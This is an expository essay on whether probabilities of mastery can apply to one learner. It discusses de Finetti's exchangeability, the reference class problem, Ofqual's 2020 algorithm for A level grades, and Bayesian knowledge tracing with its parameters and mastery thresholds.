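Mislevy defended degrees of belief in educational measurement in his 1994 address to the Psychometric Society, which became his report. He treats the probabilities in test theory as strengths of belief about a student, and takes much of his account of evidence from law, where a detective works out what might have happened and a jury judges whether the evidence supports the prosecution's story. The comparison suits the degree-of-belief view because a crime happens once and the jury still has to weigh the evidence.

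Juries don't usually calculate probabilities, though. Mislevy recognises that legal reasoning mostly uses an older kind of probability, a conviction that may have no number. To calculate a probability, an assessor needs a list of the answers a student might give and a model of how likely each answer is for students who know different things. Mislevy also insists that answers become evidence only in relation to a particular claim. Mira's score of eight out of ten is direct evidence of how much of the question pool she can do, but the score alone doesn't show whether she is missing a step such as simplifying.

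Levy argues more bluntly that Bayesian methods let teachers and researchers "say what they mean and mean what they say" about a student, a phrase he borrows. With large samples or vague priors, frequentist methods often produce nearly the same numbers, but only Bayesians can interpret them as probabilities about the student. Levy adds that people can use Bayesian methods without accepting that probability is belief, but they then need another explanation of what the 0.75 means for a particular student.

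Mislevy also allows for reasoning about the model, which calculation within the model can't replace. Before the test, the third teacher's prior gave Mira about 1 chance in 220 of scoring eight or more. Conditioning takes that teacher to 0.2 percent but doesn't test her assumptions. A sensible teacher would also ask whether her low opinion of Mira had been fair, or whether Mira had seen the items before.

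## When a group's frequency may be applied to one learner

A teacher who takes her prior from earlier pupils has to decide whether Mira belongs with them. De Finetti made this kind of decision precise. A person regards a set of cases as exchangeable if their order, or the names attached to them, makes no difference to her probabilities. For example, a computer might pick a run of items for Mira at random. Her teacher regards the answers as exchangeable if, before seeing them, she gives the same probability to any two sequences of equal length with the same number of right answers, such as "right, right, wrong" and "wrong, right, right". If she expected Mira to tire, she would not regard them as exchangeable, because wrong answers would be more likely near the end.

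Exchangeability is weaker than independence. Dawid describes a person who knows nothing about a coin and gives heads on the 101st toss a probability of about 0.5. After hearing that 75 of the first 100 tosses were heads, this person may well raise it to nearly 0.75, whatever order the heads came in. Someone who thought the tosses independent would not change the probability after hearing the same result.

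De Finetti's theorem, published in 1937, concerns a series of cases that could go on for ever. If the teacher regards all of Mira's possible answers as exchangeable, she must be certain that Mira's share of right answers will settle on some limit, p. She usually doesn't know p, but her opinions about the answers fix a probability distribution for it, F. For any particular sequence of n answers with k right ones,

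P(sequence) = ∫ p^k (1 − p)^(n − k) dF(p), with p running from 0 to 1.

The expression inside the integral is the probability of the sequence if Mira's answers were independent and each were right with probability p. The integral averages this over the possible values of p, giving more weight to values the teacher finds more probable. With a flat prior, every sequence of eight right answers and two wrong ones has probability 1/495. There are 45 such sequences, so a score of eight has probability 1/11, as does every other score from 0 to 10.

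A subjectivist who starts with only opinions about single answers ends up believing in a limiting frequency, p. If she learned only that p was 0.8, she would have to give every answer, including the next one, a probability of 0.8. Frequentists also want to apply the frequency to single answers, but Dawid points out that nothing in the frequency theory itself justifies this. They usually also require that the trials repeat the same thing under identical conditions.

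The requirement that trials be identical is much harder to meet than exchangeability. Trials are identical only if they share every relevant characteristic, whereas a person can regard them as exchangeable whenever she has no reason to tell them apart. If a thousand students sit an examination, some are much more able than others, so a frequentist can't call them identical. An examiner who knows nothing about any of them can still treat their results as exchangeable.

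The theorem does not guarantee that the examiner or the teacher is right. Mira's teacher is certain that the share of right answers will settle, but only because she treats their order as irrelevant. If Mira is learning, the share may keep rising, and the teacher was wrong to ignore the order.

The theorem also requires an infinite series of answers. Suppose the teacher knows that Mira will get exactly one of two items right and thinks each is equally likely to be that one. Her answers are then exchangeable, but no distribution for p can reproduce the teacher's opinion, since any p above zero leaves some chance of two right answers. The theorem is still very nearly correct for a ten-item test drawn from a pool of thousands.

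### Karl's Statistics examination

Dawid uses the example of Karl, a student about to sit a Statistics exam, to show that exchangeability does not settle which group's frequency to apply to a learner. Karl's teacher has the results of many students on many papers. She has no prior knowledge of which students are able or which papers are hard, so she regards the students as exchangeable with one another, and likewise the papers. Dawid gives no figures, but Karl might have failed 10 percent of his other papers, while 40 percent of the other students failed Statistics and 20 percent of all results were fails.

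The teacher may take Karl's risk of failing to be 10 percent because the papers are exchangeable, or 40 percent because the students are. Each figure is correct for someone who knows only that rate, but the teacher knows both and ought to take into account that Karl is a good student facing a hard paper.

One simple way to combine them uses odds, as Rasch's model does. The overall odds of failing are 1 to 4. Karl's odds, 1 to 9, are 4/9 of that, and the odds on the Statistics paper, 2 to 3, are 8/3 of it. If the two factors multiply, Karl's odds of failing Statistics are

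1/4 × 4/9 × 8/3 = 8/27,

which is a probability of 8/35, or about 23 percent. This is only an illustration. Nothing in the teacher's judgements of exchangeability implies that the factors multiply, and the calculation treats averages over many students and papers as if they belonged to one typical student and one typical paper. The mathematicians Aldous and Hoover worked out, around 1980, the general form that opinions must take if a person regards both students and papers as exchangeable. Dawid says that their result settles the matter in principle but is very hard to apply.

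Karl's record on the Statistics paper itself would be better still. Suppose he could resit it as often as he liked, the teacher regarded the attempts as exchangeable, and he failed 30 percent of them in the long run. This rate may be higher than 23 percent because he finds Statistics harder than his other results suggest. Anyone who knew his long-run failure rate could ignore every other result on file, including those of other students.

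In practice the teacher doesn't know any of these long-run rates exactly, and she may also know something else about Karl. Suppose she knows only that 40 percent of students fail the Statistics paper, and then learns that Karl took a preparatory course. She still expects 40 percent of students to fail, but she can't apply that rate to Karl, because he is no longer interchangeable with the rest. If a quarter of the students took the course and 16 percent of them fail, compared with 48 percent of the others, the overall rate is still 40 percent, but the rate for Karl is 16 percent. If nobody has counted how many students from the course fail, she knows that 40 percent is probably too high for Karl but has no frequency to use instead.

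When exchangeability holds only within groups, de Finetti called it partial exchangeability. For example, a teacher might separate students who took a course from those who did not. Swapping results within a group would not change her probabilities, but swapping results between groups could. Under a version of de Finetti's theorem, each group then has its own limiting frequency, and the teacher has a joint distribution for the two frequencies. Results from one group can still be evidence about the other. If many students who took the course fail, she may decide that the exam is unusually hard and expect more failures in the other group.

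The same goes for a pupil who does plain sums better than word problems. Her teacher can treat the plain sums as exchangeable with one another, do the same for the word problems, and estimate the share of correct answers for each group. But the theorem applies to whatever groups the teacher chooses, and the teacher has to decide how many there should be.

### Resits that change the student

Dawid doubts that Karl's long-run failure rate on the Statistics paper is his true risk, though it looks like the best candidate. Suppose that each pass makes Karl more confident and each fail makes him less so. Dawid represents his resits by an urn that starts with one red ball, for a pass, and one green ball, for a fail. For each attempt, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. Karl's chance of passing is 1/2 at the first attempt. At the second it is 2/3 if he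 passed the first, and 1/3 if he failed it.

The probability of a sequence of results doesn't depend on their order. Pass, pass, fail has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and fail, pass, pass has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12. The attempts are exchangeable, so Karl's share of passes will approach a limit. But no fact about Karl at the start determines that limit. It is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and his early results influence it most.

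After eight passes and two fails, the urn holds nine red balls and three green ones, so the chance of another pass is 0.75. After Mira got eight of ten items right, a teacher with a flat prior gave her the same chance of getting the next one right. Every sequence of results has the same probability under the urn as under a fixed, unknown p with a flat prior. So no one can tell from one student's results, however many there are, which of the two produced them.

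After eight correct answers out of ten, the teacher put the probability of mastery, meaning that p is at least 0.8, at 38 percent. If Mira's p is fixed, the 38 percent is uncertainty about something already true or false of her, but if her record works like the urn, it is a forecast of a limit that depends on her future answers.

To distinguish the two models, a school could pick some students at random and hide their results from them, so that the results could not affect their confidence. Their pass rates would be as spread out as everyone else's if each student has a fixed p, but would all stay close to one half under the urn model.

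Without such an experiment, it would be easy to mistake luck for talent. Dawid quotes the statistician V. R. Cane, who imagined growing several clones under the same conditions. An observer might look for a cause when they settled at different values, though chance alone could explain the differences. Similarly, if a hundred students all started with Karl's urn, some would end up passing nearly every time and others hardly ever. Dawid thinks this matters for predictions about offenders, since committing one crime may make the next more likely.

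Karl's teacher can bet on his first attempt without settling any of this. Half the balls in the urn are red, and the average of her distribution for the long-run pass rate is also one half. Someone with a real urn could count the balls, but the teacher can't check Karl's pass rate that way. Dawid concludes that her one half describes her own opinion and has limited relevance for anyone else.

### Which group should the teacher use?

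Karl has several risks, as Mr. X had several death rates, because he belongs to several groups. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and the groups reference classes. In 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote that her doctors put her risk of breast cancer at 87 percent, and that the risk is different for each woman. Dawid thinks the number came from the website of a genetics company, which gave "up to 87%" as the risk by age 70 for people with a mutation in either of two genes. If so, the figure was the top of a range for a group.

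Reichenbach's classic answer is to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist, though Venn had stated most of this rule in 1866. Thorn, in *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, illustrates it with his neighbour's dog, Flint. If we know only that 5 percent of dogs have fleas, the probability that Flint has them is 0.05. If we then learn the rate for dachshunds, we should use that instead, because Flint is a dachshund.

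The rule doesn't settle the matter when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. Thorn supposes that 60 percent of small-breed dogs live to twelve, that 40 percent of boarhounds do, and that Flint belongs to both groups, but nobody has statistics for small boarhounds. Reichenbach advised making no judgement. Thorn thinks it reasonable to conclude that Flint's probability of living to twelve is between 0.4 and 0.6.

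Karl's case shows that such a range can mislead when more is known. His own fail rate was 10 percent and the paper's was 40 percent, and the combined figure of 23 percent lay between them. But if half of all results had been fails instead of a fifth, both rates would have been below average, and the same calculation would have put his risk of failing at about 7 percent, outside the range.

Narrowing the class also ends in a class of one, as it did with Mira, where the frequency is 0 or 1. The philosopher Henry Kyburg avoided this by stating frequencies as ranges. On his rule, the range for a narrower class replaces the range for a broader one unless it includes all of the broader range. In Thorn's example, if 25 percent of Californians have a university degree, and we know only that between 10 and 40 percent of southern Californians do, we should keep using 25 percent for someone from the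 south. The range for a class of one is 0 to 100 percent, so it never replaces the range for a broader class.

Kyburg's rule would let Mira's teacher estimate her chance of mastery from the share of masters among pupils who scored eight out of ten, even though Mira also belongs to narrower groups that the teacher knows nothing about. This seems sensible, and it blocks the argument that the share is useless because one could always narrow the group until only Mira is left. The rule doesn't answer von Mises, who denied that a group's frequency is the probability for any one member. Thorn also argues that the rule allows some inferences it should block.

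Another difficulty is that anyone can invent a narrow class to get the result they want. A class made up of Flint and all the dachshunds that died before the age of twelve is narrower than the class of dachshunds, and almost none of its members reach twelve. One could do the same to Mira by grouping her with every pupil who has failed to master fractions. Everybody agrees that such classes don't count, but Thorn complains that earlier theories excluded them with an unexplained notion of suitable properties. He proposes criteria for which statistics are relevant.

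### Why Bayesians have the problem too

Hájek argued in 2007 that the other interpretations of probability have their own versions of the reference class problem, though people often present it as a fatal objection to the frequency view alone. The propensity view's version is the difficulty of deciding whether Mira's bad night's sleep is part of the set-up.

A subjectivist teacher can report how confident she is that a learner has mastered the material without first choosing a group whose frequency applies to that learner. Hájek objects that if any coherent number will do, it is unclear why anyone should act on it, and he calls accounts of this kind "no-theory" theories. A subjectivist can make degrees of belief more useful by requiring them to match known frequencies, but then the teacher, like the frequentist, has to decide which group's frequency to use.

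Thorn thinks such arguments prove less than they seem to. In his view, people who call the reference class problem decisive mostly describe it rather than argue for that conclusion, and Hájek's scepticism about applying group frequencies to individuals depends on peculiar features of Reichenbach's version. This is a fair reply to the claim that no class is a better choice than another, since the rate for dachshunds is plainly a better guide to Flint than the rate for all dogs. But a full answer to Hájek requires a rule that always picks the class, and neither Reichenbach's rule nor Kyburg's does.

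Hájek divides the problem into a metaphysical part and an epistemological part. The metaphysical part is the question of what Mira's probability of mastery could be if the classes she belongs to have different frequencies of mastery. He thinks we can dissolve it by treating every probability as the probability of one thing given another. Mira then has one probability of mastery given eight right answers out of ten, and another given that her only mistakes were in simplifying. The two don't contradict each other, just as a town can be ten miles from one city and fifty from another.

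The epistemological part, which Hájek concedes remains, is which of these probabilities the teacher should use when she decides whether to move Mira on. The usual Bayesian advice is to condition on everything she knows. That singles out one probability, but she can't find it by counting, because no group of pupils will match everything she knows about Mira. She has to estimate it from the groups she has figures for, and another careful teacher may estimate it differently.

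Doctors face the same choice with patients. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, criticises the philosopher Jonathan Fuller's proposal that doctors avoid the problem by treating probabilities about individual patients as degrees of belief. Devanesan argues that the hard part is deciding which objective considerations matter, and that calling the result a belief doesn't help. Devanesan seems right about the choice, but Fuller's proposal still gives the number a meaning for one patient, which von Mises's theory can't do. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, argue that making many predictions at once eases the difficulty, though not for a single person taken alone.

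The choice of group would stop mattering if, as one added facts about a person, the frequency among people who matched settled on a fixed value, which Dawid calls the "deep" risk. He sees no clear reason why it should, and little evidence that it does. The evidence would be hard to collect, because the matching group shrinks with each added fact. Twenty yes-or-no facts about pupils define more than a million groups, so even a million pupils would average less than one per group.

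Using too much information is also a danger. With enough detail about the thumb, the air and the table, one could perhaps predict a coin toss perfectly, and its deep risk would be 0 or 1. Dawid suspects that nobody who talks about deep risk means information that detailed, and that the probability of heads may settle at a sensible value before the description reaches the level of molecules. But he finds this account vague even for coins, and he doesn't think that success with coins would justify assuming a deep risk for a person.

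Mastery on the pool definition has no intermediate deep risk either. As the teacher learns more about which items Mira can do, her probability that Mira has mastered fractions moves towards 0 or 1.

Dawid still sees a modest use for group figures. He and Peter Imrey use the term "individualized" risk for the frequency of an outcome among people who match someone on a chosen list of facts, to distinguish it from an individual risk. This figure can be very useful, as long as its users remember that somebody chose the list.

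### England's 2020 examination grades

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school examinations in England because of COVID-19. About 275,000 students had been due to sit A levels, which students usually take at 18 and universities use to select applicants. The fullest account of what replaced the examinations is *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), by Ofqual, the national examinations regulator.

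Schools sent in the grade that each student would most likely have achieved, and ranked their students in each subject. The teachers' grades were generous. If the examination boards had awarded them unchanged, the share of A* grades, the highest, would have risen from 7.7 percent in 2019 to 13.9 percent. Most of the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how their students would do on a good day. Earlier research suggested that teachers' predictions are right about half the time but that teachers are good at ranking students, with correlations between predicted and actual grades ranging from 0.76 to 0.85.

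So Ofqual kept the ranking and, except in small groups, discarded the grades. For each subject at each school it predicted the share of students at each grade or better from the school's results in recent years, usually three for A levels. It then corrected for how able this year's students were, judging by their earlier examination results:

new share = past share + r × (expected share now − expected share then).

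The two expected shares are those the school would have achieved if its students had done as well as students nationally with the same earlier results. The factor r is the proportion of students with earlier results on record, in this year's group or the past groups, whichever is lower. In Ofqual's worked example, 42.7 percent of a school's past students had a B or better, the expected share had risen from 38.3 to 43.7 percent, and r was 0.89, so the prediction for this year was 47.5 percent.

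The school had 35 students. Ofqual went down the teachers' ranking and gave the top 17 a B or better, because 17 out of 35 was as close as it could get to the predicted 47.5 percent. Under the prediction, 3.1 percent of students, or about one in 35, would get no passing grade, so the student ranked last was ungraded. The examination boards then moved some students near the boundaries up or down to keep the national results in line.

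Ofqual in effect treated this year's group of students as exchangeable with the school's earlier groups, after correcting for ability. That is reasonable, but the predicted share of ungraded students doesn't determine the actual number. If each of the 35 students had an independent 3.1 percent chance of being ungraded, there would be about a one in three chance that all of them were graded. Ofqual's method turned an average of about one ungraded student into a definite result for the student ranked last. The ranking is evidence that this student was the weakest, but it doesn't show that the student would have failed.

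If nobody at a school had earned an A* in the subject during those years, the best student this year could get one only if the intake was much stronger or the national adjustment moved the student up. If the intake improved as much as in Ofqual's example, the predicted share of A* grades would be 1.2 percent. In a group of 35, that is 0.4 of a student, which rounds to zero. The student's own earlier results counted only towards the group's average.

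Ofqual tested the method on 2019 results. In 51 of 55 A level subjects, the prediction was within one grade of the real result for more than 90 percent of students. Ofqual left out schools with fewer than ten students in the subject and assumed that teachers had ranked everyone correctly, which favors the method. Being within one grade is also a loose standard when there are only seven grades. In 2020, 69 percent of the grades the method produced were an A, B or C, so predicting a B for every student would have been within one grade for that 69 percent.

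Ofqual also looked at how often the predicted grade was exactly right. It found the range broadly similar to how often ordinary marking gives the grade a senior examiner would have given, so examination grades aren't exact either. But a marking error concerns work the student did, and the student can ask for a review of it, whereas a student whose grade came from the school's past results had no script to review.

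For small groups, Ofqual gave some or all of the weight to the teachers' grades, because it had found no statistical model that could predict reliably for them. This is the reference class problem in practice, since a class small enough to resemble the students closely is too small to give a steady frequency. As a result, students in small groups benefited from their teachers' optimistic grading. About 8 percent of A level entries at independent (fee-paying) schools were in small groups, compared with 0.6 percent at sixth form colleges, which are large and publicly funded. According to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020), the share of grades at A or above rose by 5.4 percentage points at the independent schools and 0.2 at the colleges. Ofqual attributed such differences mainly to the small groups. It found no evidence that the method was systematically biased against disadvantaged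 students.

The results came out on 13 August. The method had lowered 39.1 percent of the teachers' A level grades, left 58.7 percent unchanged and raised 2.2 percent. About two students in three had at least one grade lowered. On 17 August the authorities announced that every student would receive the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one. As a result, 97.8 percent of final A level grades matched the teachers' grades, and the share at A or above was 12.9 percentage points higher than in 2019.

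The withdrawal doesn't prove that the calculated grades were less accurate than the teachers' grades. Overall, the teachers' grades were almost certainly too high, and Ofqual had a good argument for not letting a student's grade depend on how generous the school had been. No one can check which grade was right for a given student, because that student never sat the examination. Ofqual's evidence supported an estimate of how many of the 35 students at a school would get each grade. To tell one of them that she had failed, Ofqual also needed evidence about her, and it had only her place in the teachers' ranking.

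## How learning software computes a probability of mastery

Unlike Ofqual in 2020, a tutoring program has answers from the pupil whose mastery it is estimating. It can start with an estimate based on earlier pupils' records and revise it after each answer. The standard method is Bayesian knowledge tracing. Albert Corbett and John Anderson, psychologists at Carnegie Mellon University, developed it for a tutor that taught students to write short programs in Lisp, adapting a calculation that Richard Atkinson had published in 1972.

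Corbett and Anderson (1992), in *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor*, followed 25 students through the first lessons. The tutor divided the material into 35 small rules and kept an estimate of the probability that the student had learned each one. In each section, students did some required exercises, then extra ones until the estimate for every rule was at least 0.95. They needed 23 extra exercises on average, but one student needed only 1 and another needed 49.

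### One answer at a time

The model allows a pupil only two states. Either she knows the skill or she doesn't, and once she has learned it she never forgets it. Four parameters describe the rest:

- L₀, the probability that she knows the skill before the first item;
- T, the probability that she learns it at any one item, if she doesn't know it yet;
- G, the probability that she guesses right without knowing it;
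- S, the probability that she slips and gets an item wrong although she knows it.

Call the current probability that she knows the skill L. After a right answer, Bayes' theorem gives

L′ = L(1 − S) / (L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G),

and after a wrong one,

L′ = LS / (LS + (1 − L)(1 − G)).

She may also have learned something from working on the item, so in both cases the program adds a share of whatever probability is left:

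new L = L′ + (1 − L′)T.

Suppose L₀ is 0.4, T is 0.1, G is 0.2 and S is 0.1, and Mira gets her first item right. Of 1,000 pupils who fit this model, 400 know the skill, and 360 of them answer correctly. Of the 600 who don't know it, 120 guess correctly. So 480 pupils answer correctly, and 360 of them, or 75 percent, already knew the skill. A tenth of the 120 guessers then learn it, so Mira's probability of mastery is now 372 out of 480, or 0.775.

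A second right answer raises Mira's probability of mastery to 0.945 and a third raises it to 0.989, past the usual threshold of 0.95, so the program moves her on after three items. If she gets the third item wrong, the probability falls to 0.716. The drop is large because a wrong answer divides the odds that she knows the skill by 0.8/0.1, or 8, while a right answer multiplies them by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5.

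The order of the answers matters too, because the model assumes that pupils improve. With these parameters, a pupil who gives three wrong answers and then three right ones has a 0.95 probability of mastery. A pupil who alternates right and wrong answers, starting with a right one, also gets three out of six but has a probability of 0.33. A teacher who regarded the six answers as exchangeable would have to give both pupils the same probability.

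A threshold such as 0.95 depends on how bad it is to move a pupil on too early and how bad it is to keep her back too long, so Bayes' theorem doesn't supply it. The teacher who thought moving Mira on and giving her another week of fractions were equally good at a probability of 0.7 should use 0.7 as her threshold. A threshold of 0.95 suits someone who values the extra week 95 percent as much as moving on a pupil who has mastered fractions.

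### Whose probability is it?

The program applies Bayes' theorem to one pupil's answers, using four parameters that come from other people. Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto (2000) explain in *Modeling Student Knowledge* that they fit the parameters in advance to the answers of a representative group that has already worked through the lessons. Mira's 0.989 is therefore a group statistic conditioned on her answers, though it looks like a degree of belief about her. It means that among pupils whom these parameters describe, 98.9 percent of those who get the first three items right know the skill afterwards.

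Von Mises could accept that sentence and still deny that 98.9 percent is Mira's own probability of mastery. A subjectivist who adopts the four parameters as her own opinions should be 98.9 percent confident that Mira has mastered the skill, if the three answers are all she has learned about Mira. A teacher who saw Mira copy the answers from a friend should be less confident.

The 0.4 is the value that, along with the other three parameters, best fits the earlier pupils' answers. Nobody counted the pupils who knew the skill. The calculation has the same form as Vervoort's example of the boxes and the defective parts, except that nobody can directly observe whether a pupil knows the skill.

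The choice of group matters here as much as it did for Karl. When Corbett and Anderson split their 25 students by scores on a later quiz and refitted the parameters for each half, the average probability of knowing a rule beforehand was 0.63 for the stronger half and 0.49 for the weaker half. They suspected that shared parameters made the program underestimate the strong students, who practiced more than they needed to, and overestimate the weak ones, who practiced too little.

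Doroudi and Brunskill (2019), in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, simulated slow learners, who had a 5 percent chance of learning the skill at each item, and fast learners, who had a 30 percent chance. Fitting one model to an equal mixture gave a learning rate of 9.6 percent, which describes neither group. When pupils passed at a 0.95 probability of mastery on this model, 5.5 percent of the slow learners had not learned the skill, compared with 0.3 percent of the fast ones. In a class with equal numbers of each, about 3 percent of passes would be wrong, which is within the 5 percent that the threshold allows. The probability was therefore sound for the class as a whole but too high for its slow learners. Giving each group its own parameters narrowed the gap to 3 percent for slow learners and 2 percent for fast ones.

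Corbett and colleagues similarly adjust the parameters for each student. They convert each parameter to odds and multiply the odds by a weight for that student. An initial probability of 0.4 is odds of 2 to 3, so a weight of 2 makes the odds 4 to 3 and the probability 0.57. The weight depends on the student's errors so far, using a formula estimated from another representative group. This makes the estimate more specific to the student, but the effect of the student's errors still depends on what similar errors indicated about other students.

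### One threshold for two questions

A 95 percent probability of mastery could mean that a pupil has probably mastered the skill, or that she has mastered 95 percent of it. In *Conceptual Issues in Mastery Criteria*, Pelánek (2018) distinguishes the certainty of the estimate from the degree of a pupil's knowledge, and argues that software often confuses the two. If knowledge is all or nothing, the 0.95 in knowledge tracing refers only to certainty. He thinks this assumption may be reasonable for a narrow skill such as adding fractions with the same denominator. Many programs apply the model to broader topics, where pupils can know half of the material, so the number mixes degree with certainty.

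On Mira's original test, she got eight answers out of ten right. With the parameters above, that score gives a probability of more than 99.9 percent that she knows the skill, regardless of the order of her answers. With a flat prior on her true proportion, the same score gave a 38 percent probability that she could answer at least 80 percent of the pool. The first calculation includes only two possibilities, that a pupil is right 90 percent of the time or 20 percent of the time. It therefore leaves out a pupil who is right 70 percent of the time, and eight out of ten is far more likely at 90 percent than at 20 percent.

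Such a pupil will pass easily, because with these parameters three right answers in a row raise the probability of mastery above 0.95, however badly she has done before. Even a pupil with a 50% chance of getting each item right would need only 14 items on average to get three in a row.

Pelánek proposes a rule with two thresholds. Let θ be the pupil's degree of knowledge. She passes if

P(θ ≥ Tₘ) ≥ Tᵤ,

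where Tₘ is the degree of knowledge that counts as mastery and Tᵤ is the certainty required. The pool definition fits this rule exactly, with θ as the true proportion and Tₘ as 0.8. If Tᵤ is 0.95 and the prior is flat, Mira needs 13 right answers in a row, since ten out of ten gives only 91 percent.

To allow for learning, Pelánek uses a model with several levels of knowledge. At each item the pupil either stays at her level or moves up one, and the chance of a right answer rises with the level along an S-shaped curve. The program keeps a probability for every level and revises them after each answer. In his example, a pupil gets six of the first eleven items wrong and the next eight right. The probability that she has reached the required level is 0.01 after five answers and 0.26 after ten, and it passes 0.95 only at the nineteenth. Under knowledge tracing with Mira's parameters, she would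 have passed at the thirteenth, with seven right and six wrong.

Those parameters were not fitted to pupils like his, so Pelánek ran a fairer comparison. He simulated pupils whose knowledge came in degrees, fitted knowledge tracing to their answers, and set the mastery threshold at 0.95 for both models. The model with several levels passed pupils a little after they had reached mastery, which is unavoidable when answers are noisy. Knowledge tracing nearly always passed them too early.

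The fitted slip rate also depended on the amount of data. It was 31 percent with 15 answers from each pupil and 7 percent with 50, though nothing about the pupils had changed. In the simulation, pupils who knew the topic hardly ever got an item wrong. Pelánek suspects that the high slip and guess rates in published studies may likewise come from using a two-state model to describe partial knowledge.

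He admits that this test favours his own model, which generated the simulated pupils and had the correct parameters. He doesn't expect the model to make very different decisions in real software, where one would have to estimate those parameters, and he offers it mainly as a way to think clearly about thresholds. In practice, he suggests, a program might report a pupil's average performance and number of attempts separately. His simulation still shows that a program can apply Bayes' theorem correctly and produce a "95 percent" that is wrong most of the time, if it starts from a false assumption about what it means to know something.

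### Can the answers settle the parameters?

More basically, past pupils' answers might not determine the parameters at all. In *Identifiability*, Beck and Chang (2007) gave three sets of parameters that predict the same average performance at every stage of practice. All three have a learning rate of 10 percent and a slip rate of 5 percent, but they differ in how often pupils guess right and how many know the skill at the start. The last two columns of the table follow from the formulas above.

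| Guess rate | Knows at the start | First answer right | Knows after one right answer | Next answer right after one right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56% | 53% | 100% | 95% |
| 30% | 36% | 53% | 68% | 74% |
| 53% | 1% | 53% | 12% | 58% |

Averaged over all pupils, the chance of a right answer at item n is

(1 − S) − (1 − S − G)(1 − L₀)(1 − T)^(n − 1).

In the formula for a whole class's learning curve, the guess rate and the initial knowledge appear only in the product (1 − S − G)(1 − L₀), which is about 0.42 for all three sets. A higher guess rate can therefore offset lower initial knowledge, and the two can't be separated from the curve alone. In *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, van de Sande (2013) derived the general result that this curve depends on three quantities, although the model has four parameters.

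Beck and Chang concluded that it makes no sense to ask which set of parameters is correct. By their count, a pupil needs 24 items to master the skill if nobody guesses and 32 if the guess rate is 53 percent, and the data give no reason to prefer either figure.

Doroudi and Brunskill (2017), in *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, replied that the parameters are identifiable under mild conditions. They relied on an existing theorem about hidden Markov models, a family of models with unseen states that includes knowledge tracing. The table suggests why, since its three parameter sets predict the same averages but different sequences of answers. Among 1,000 pupils, about 505 would get both of the first two items right if nobody guessed, 395 with a guess rate of 30 percent and 309 with 53 percent. A school with records of individual pupils could count how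 many got both right and see which set fits best. Some condition is necessary, because no sequence of answers could distinguish pupils who have the skill from those who lack it if both were equally likely to answer correctly.

Pupils' answers can separate Beck and Chang's three sets, so the frequentist and the subjectivist can both treat the choice between them as a question of evidence. If no answers could ever separate the sets, as Beck and Chang claimed, no frequency of answers would depend on whether a pupil started with a 56 percent chance of knowing the skill or a 1 percent chance. De Finetti, who gave probabilities only to events somebody can verify, would then have had reason to treat the two figures as different ways of organising the same predictions. Someone who thinks that knowing is a real condition of the child would have to say that one figure is nearer the truth, although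 nobody could find out which. Dawid's comparison of the urn and the fixed proportion is a case of this kind, because both give the same probability to every sequence of one student's results.

But the theorem helps only if the two-state model is true. It guarantees that enough data will determine the four numbers, but not that pupils in the upper state know the skill. Doroudi and Brunskill call the real difficulty semantic model degeneracy, in which the best-fitting parameters can contradict the ideas behind the model. In later simulations, they generated pupils who improved gradually and fitted knowledge tracing to them. The estimated slip rate was between 41 and 45 percent, so a pupil in the "known" state would get only 55 to 59 percent of items right. When the probability of that state reached 0.95, slow learners were answering 49 percent of items correctly on average and fast learners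 60 percent. The 95 percent was a reasonable probability of being in the upper state, but neither group was near the 80 percent standard for mastery.

Researchers avoid such results by building their judgement into the model before fitting it. Beck and Chang gave each parameter a prior, and the one for initial knowledge was equivalent to having already seen nine children who knew a word and six who didn't. They tested the method on data from 360 children, mostly aged six to eight, who had read aloud to a computer that scored them by speech recognition. They treated each of 3,532 words as a separate skill. Without the priors, the fitted model implied that a child would need 5,306 encounters with the word "Rome" to master it and 22,313 with "twist". With the priors, the figures were 16 and 15.

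Beck and Chang could check some consequences of these judgements, so the judgements were not arbitrary. Children should know common words better than rare ones before they start. Word frequency accounted for 16 percent of the variation in estimated initial knowledge with the priors and 1 percent without them, although the priors were the same for every word. Predictions of new children's answers improved only slightly, from 0.614 to 0.620 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The two versions therefore predicted answers almost equally well but gave very different estimates of how soon a child would master a word. Data like these give very little help to an objectivist who wants to derive the probability of mastery from counted answers alone.

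### How newer models express uncertainty

Knowledge tracing is still widely used, partly because teachers find a probability of mastery easy to interpret. In *How Much Mastery is Enough Mastery?*, Zhang, Vanacore and colleagues (2025) applied it to Rori, a mathematics tutor that pupils in seven African countries use through WhatsApp. To avoid degenerate results, they capped the guess and slip rates at 30 percent, the learning rate at 10 percent and initial knowledge at 50 percent. They found that a mastery threshold of 0.98 was associated with better results in the next lesson than a threshold of 0.95.

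Most of the lessons had ten questions. In Zhang and colleagues' results, about 70 percent of the estimates at the end were 0.98 or higher, 13 percent were below 0.3, and the remaining sixth were in between. They take this to mean that most pupils either had mastered the skill or knew little of it. They may be right, but the model could also be the reason. As with Mira's eight out of ten, a model with two states will be nearly certain after ten answers even about a pupil who is somewhere in the middle.

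The parameters are also uncertain, but ordinary fitting picks the single best set and treats it as exact. *StanBKT*, by Siddhartha Pradhan and colleagues, fits knowledge tracing with Stan, a programming language for Bayesian statistics that can return a whole distribution of plausible parameter values. Suppose the records of earlier pupils leave it equally likely that the guess rate is 20 or 40 percent, with Mira's other parameters as before. After three right answers, her probability of mastery is 0.989 if the guess rate is 20 percent and 0.92 if it is 40 percent. Averaging the two, weighted by how well each guess rate predicted her answers, gives 0.952, just enough to pass.

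A strict Bayesian can act on the 0.952 alone, because Bayesian decision theory averages over unknowns. The spread is still worth reporting to the teacher, because it shows how much Mira's estimate could change without another answer from her. If data from a few hundred more pupils showed that the guess rate was 40 percent, her estimate would fall back below the threshold.

Some researchers have recently tried to get more from neural networks than a prediction of a pupil's next answer. Variational methods describe a hidden quantity with a probability distribution instead of a single value, and *UNVaMP* (2026) uses such a method to regularise a neural network's representation of how a pupil's knowledge changes. The distribution can show uncertainty about a pupil, but it will help a teacher only if the hidden quantity corresponds to something she would call mastery.

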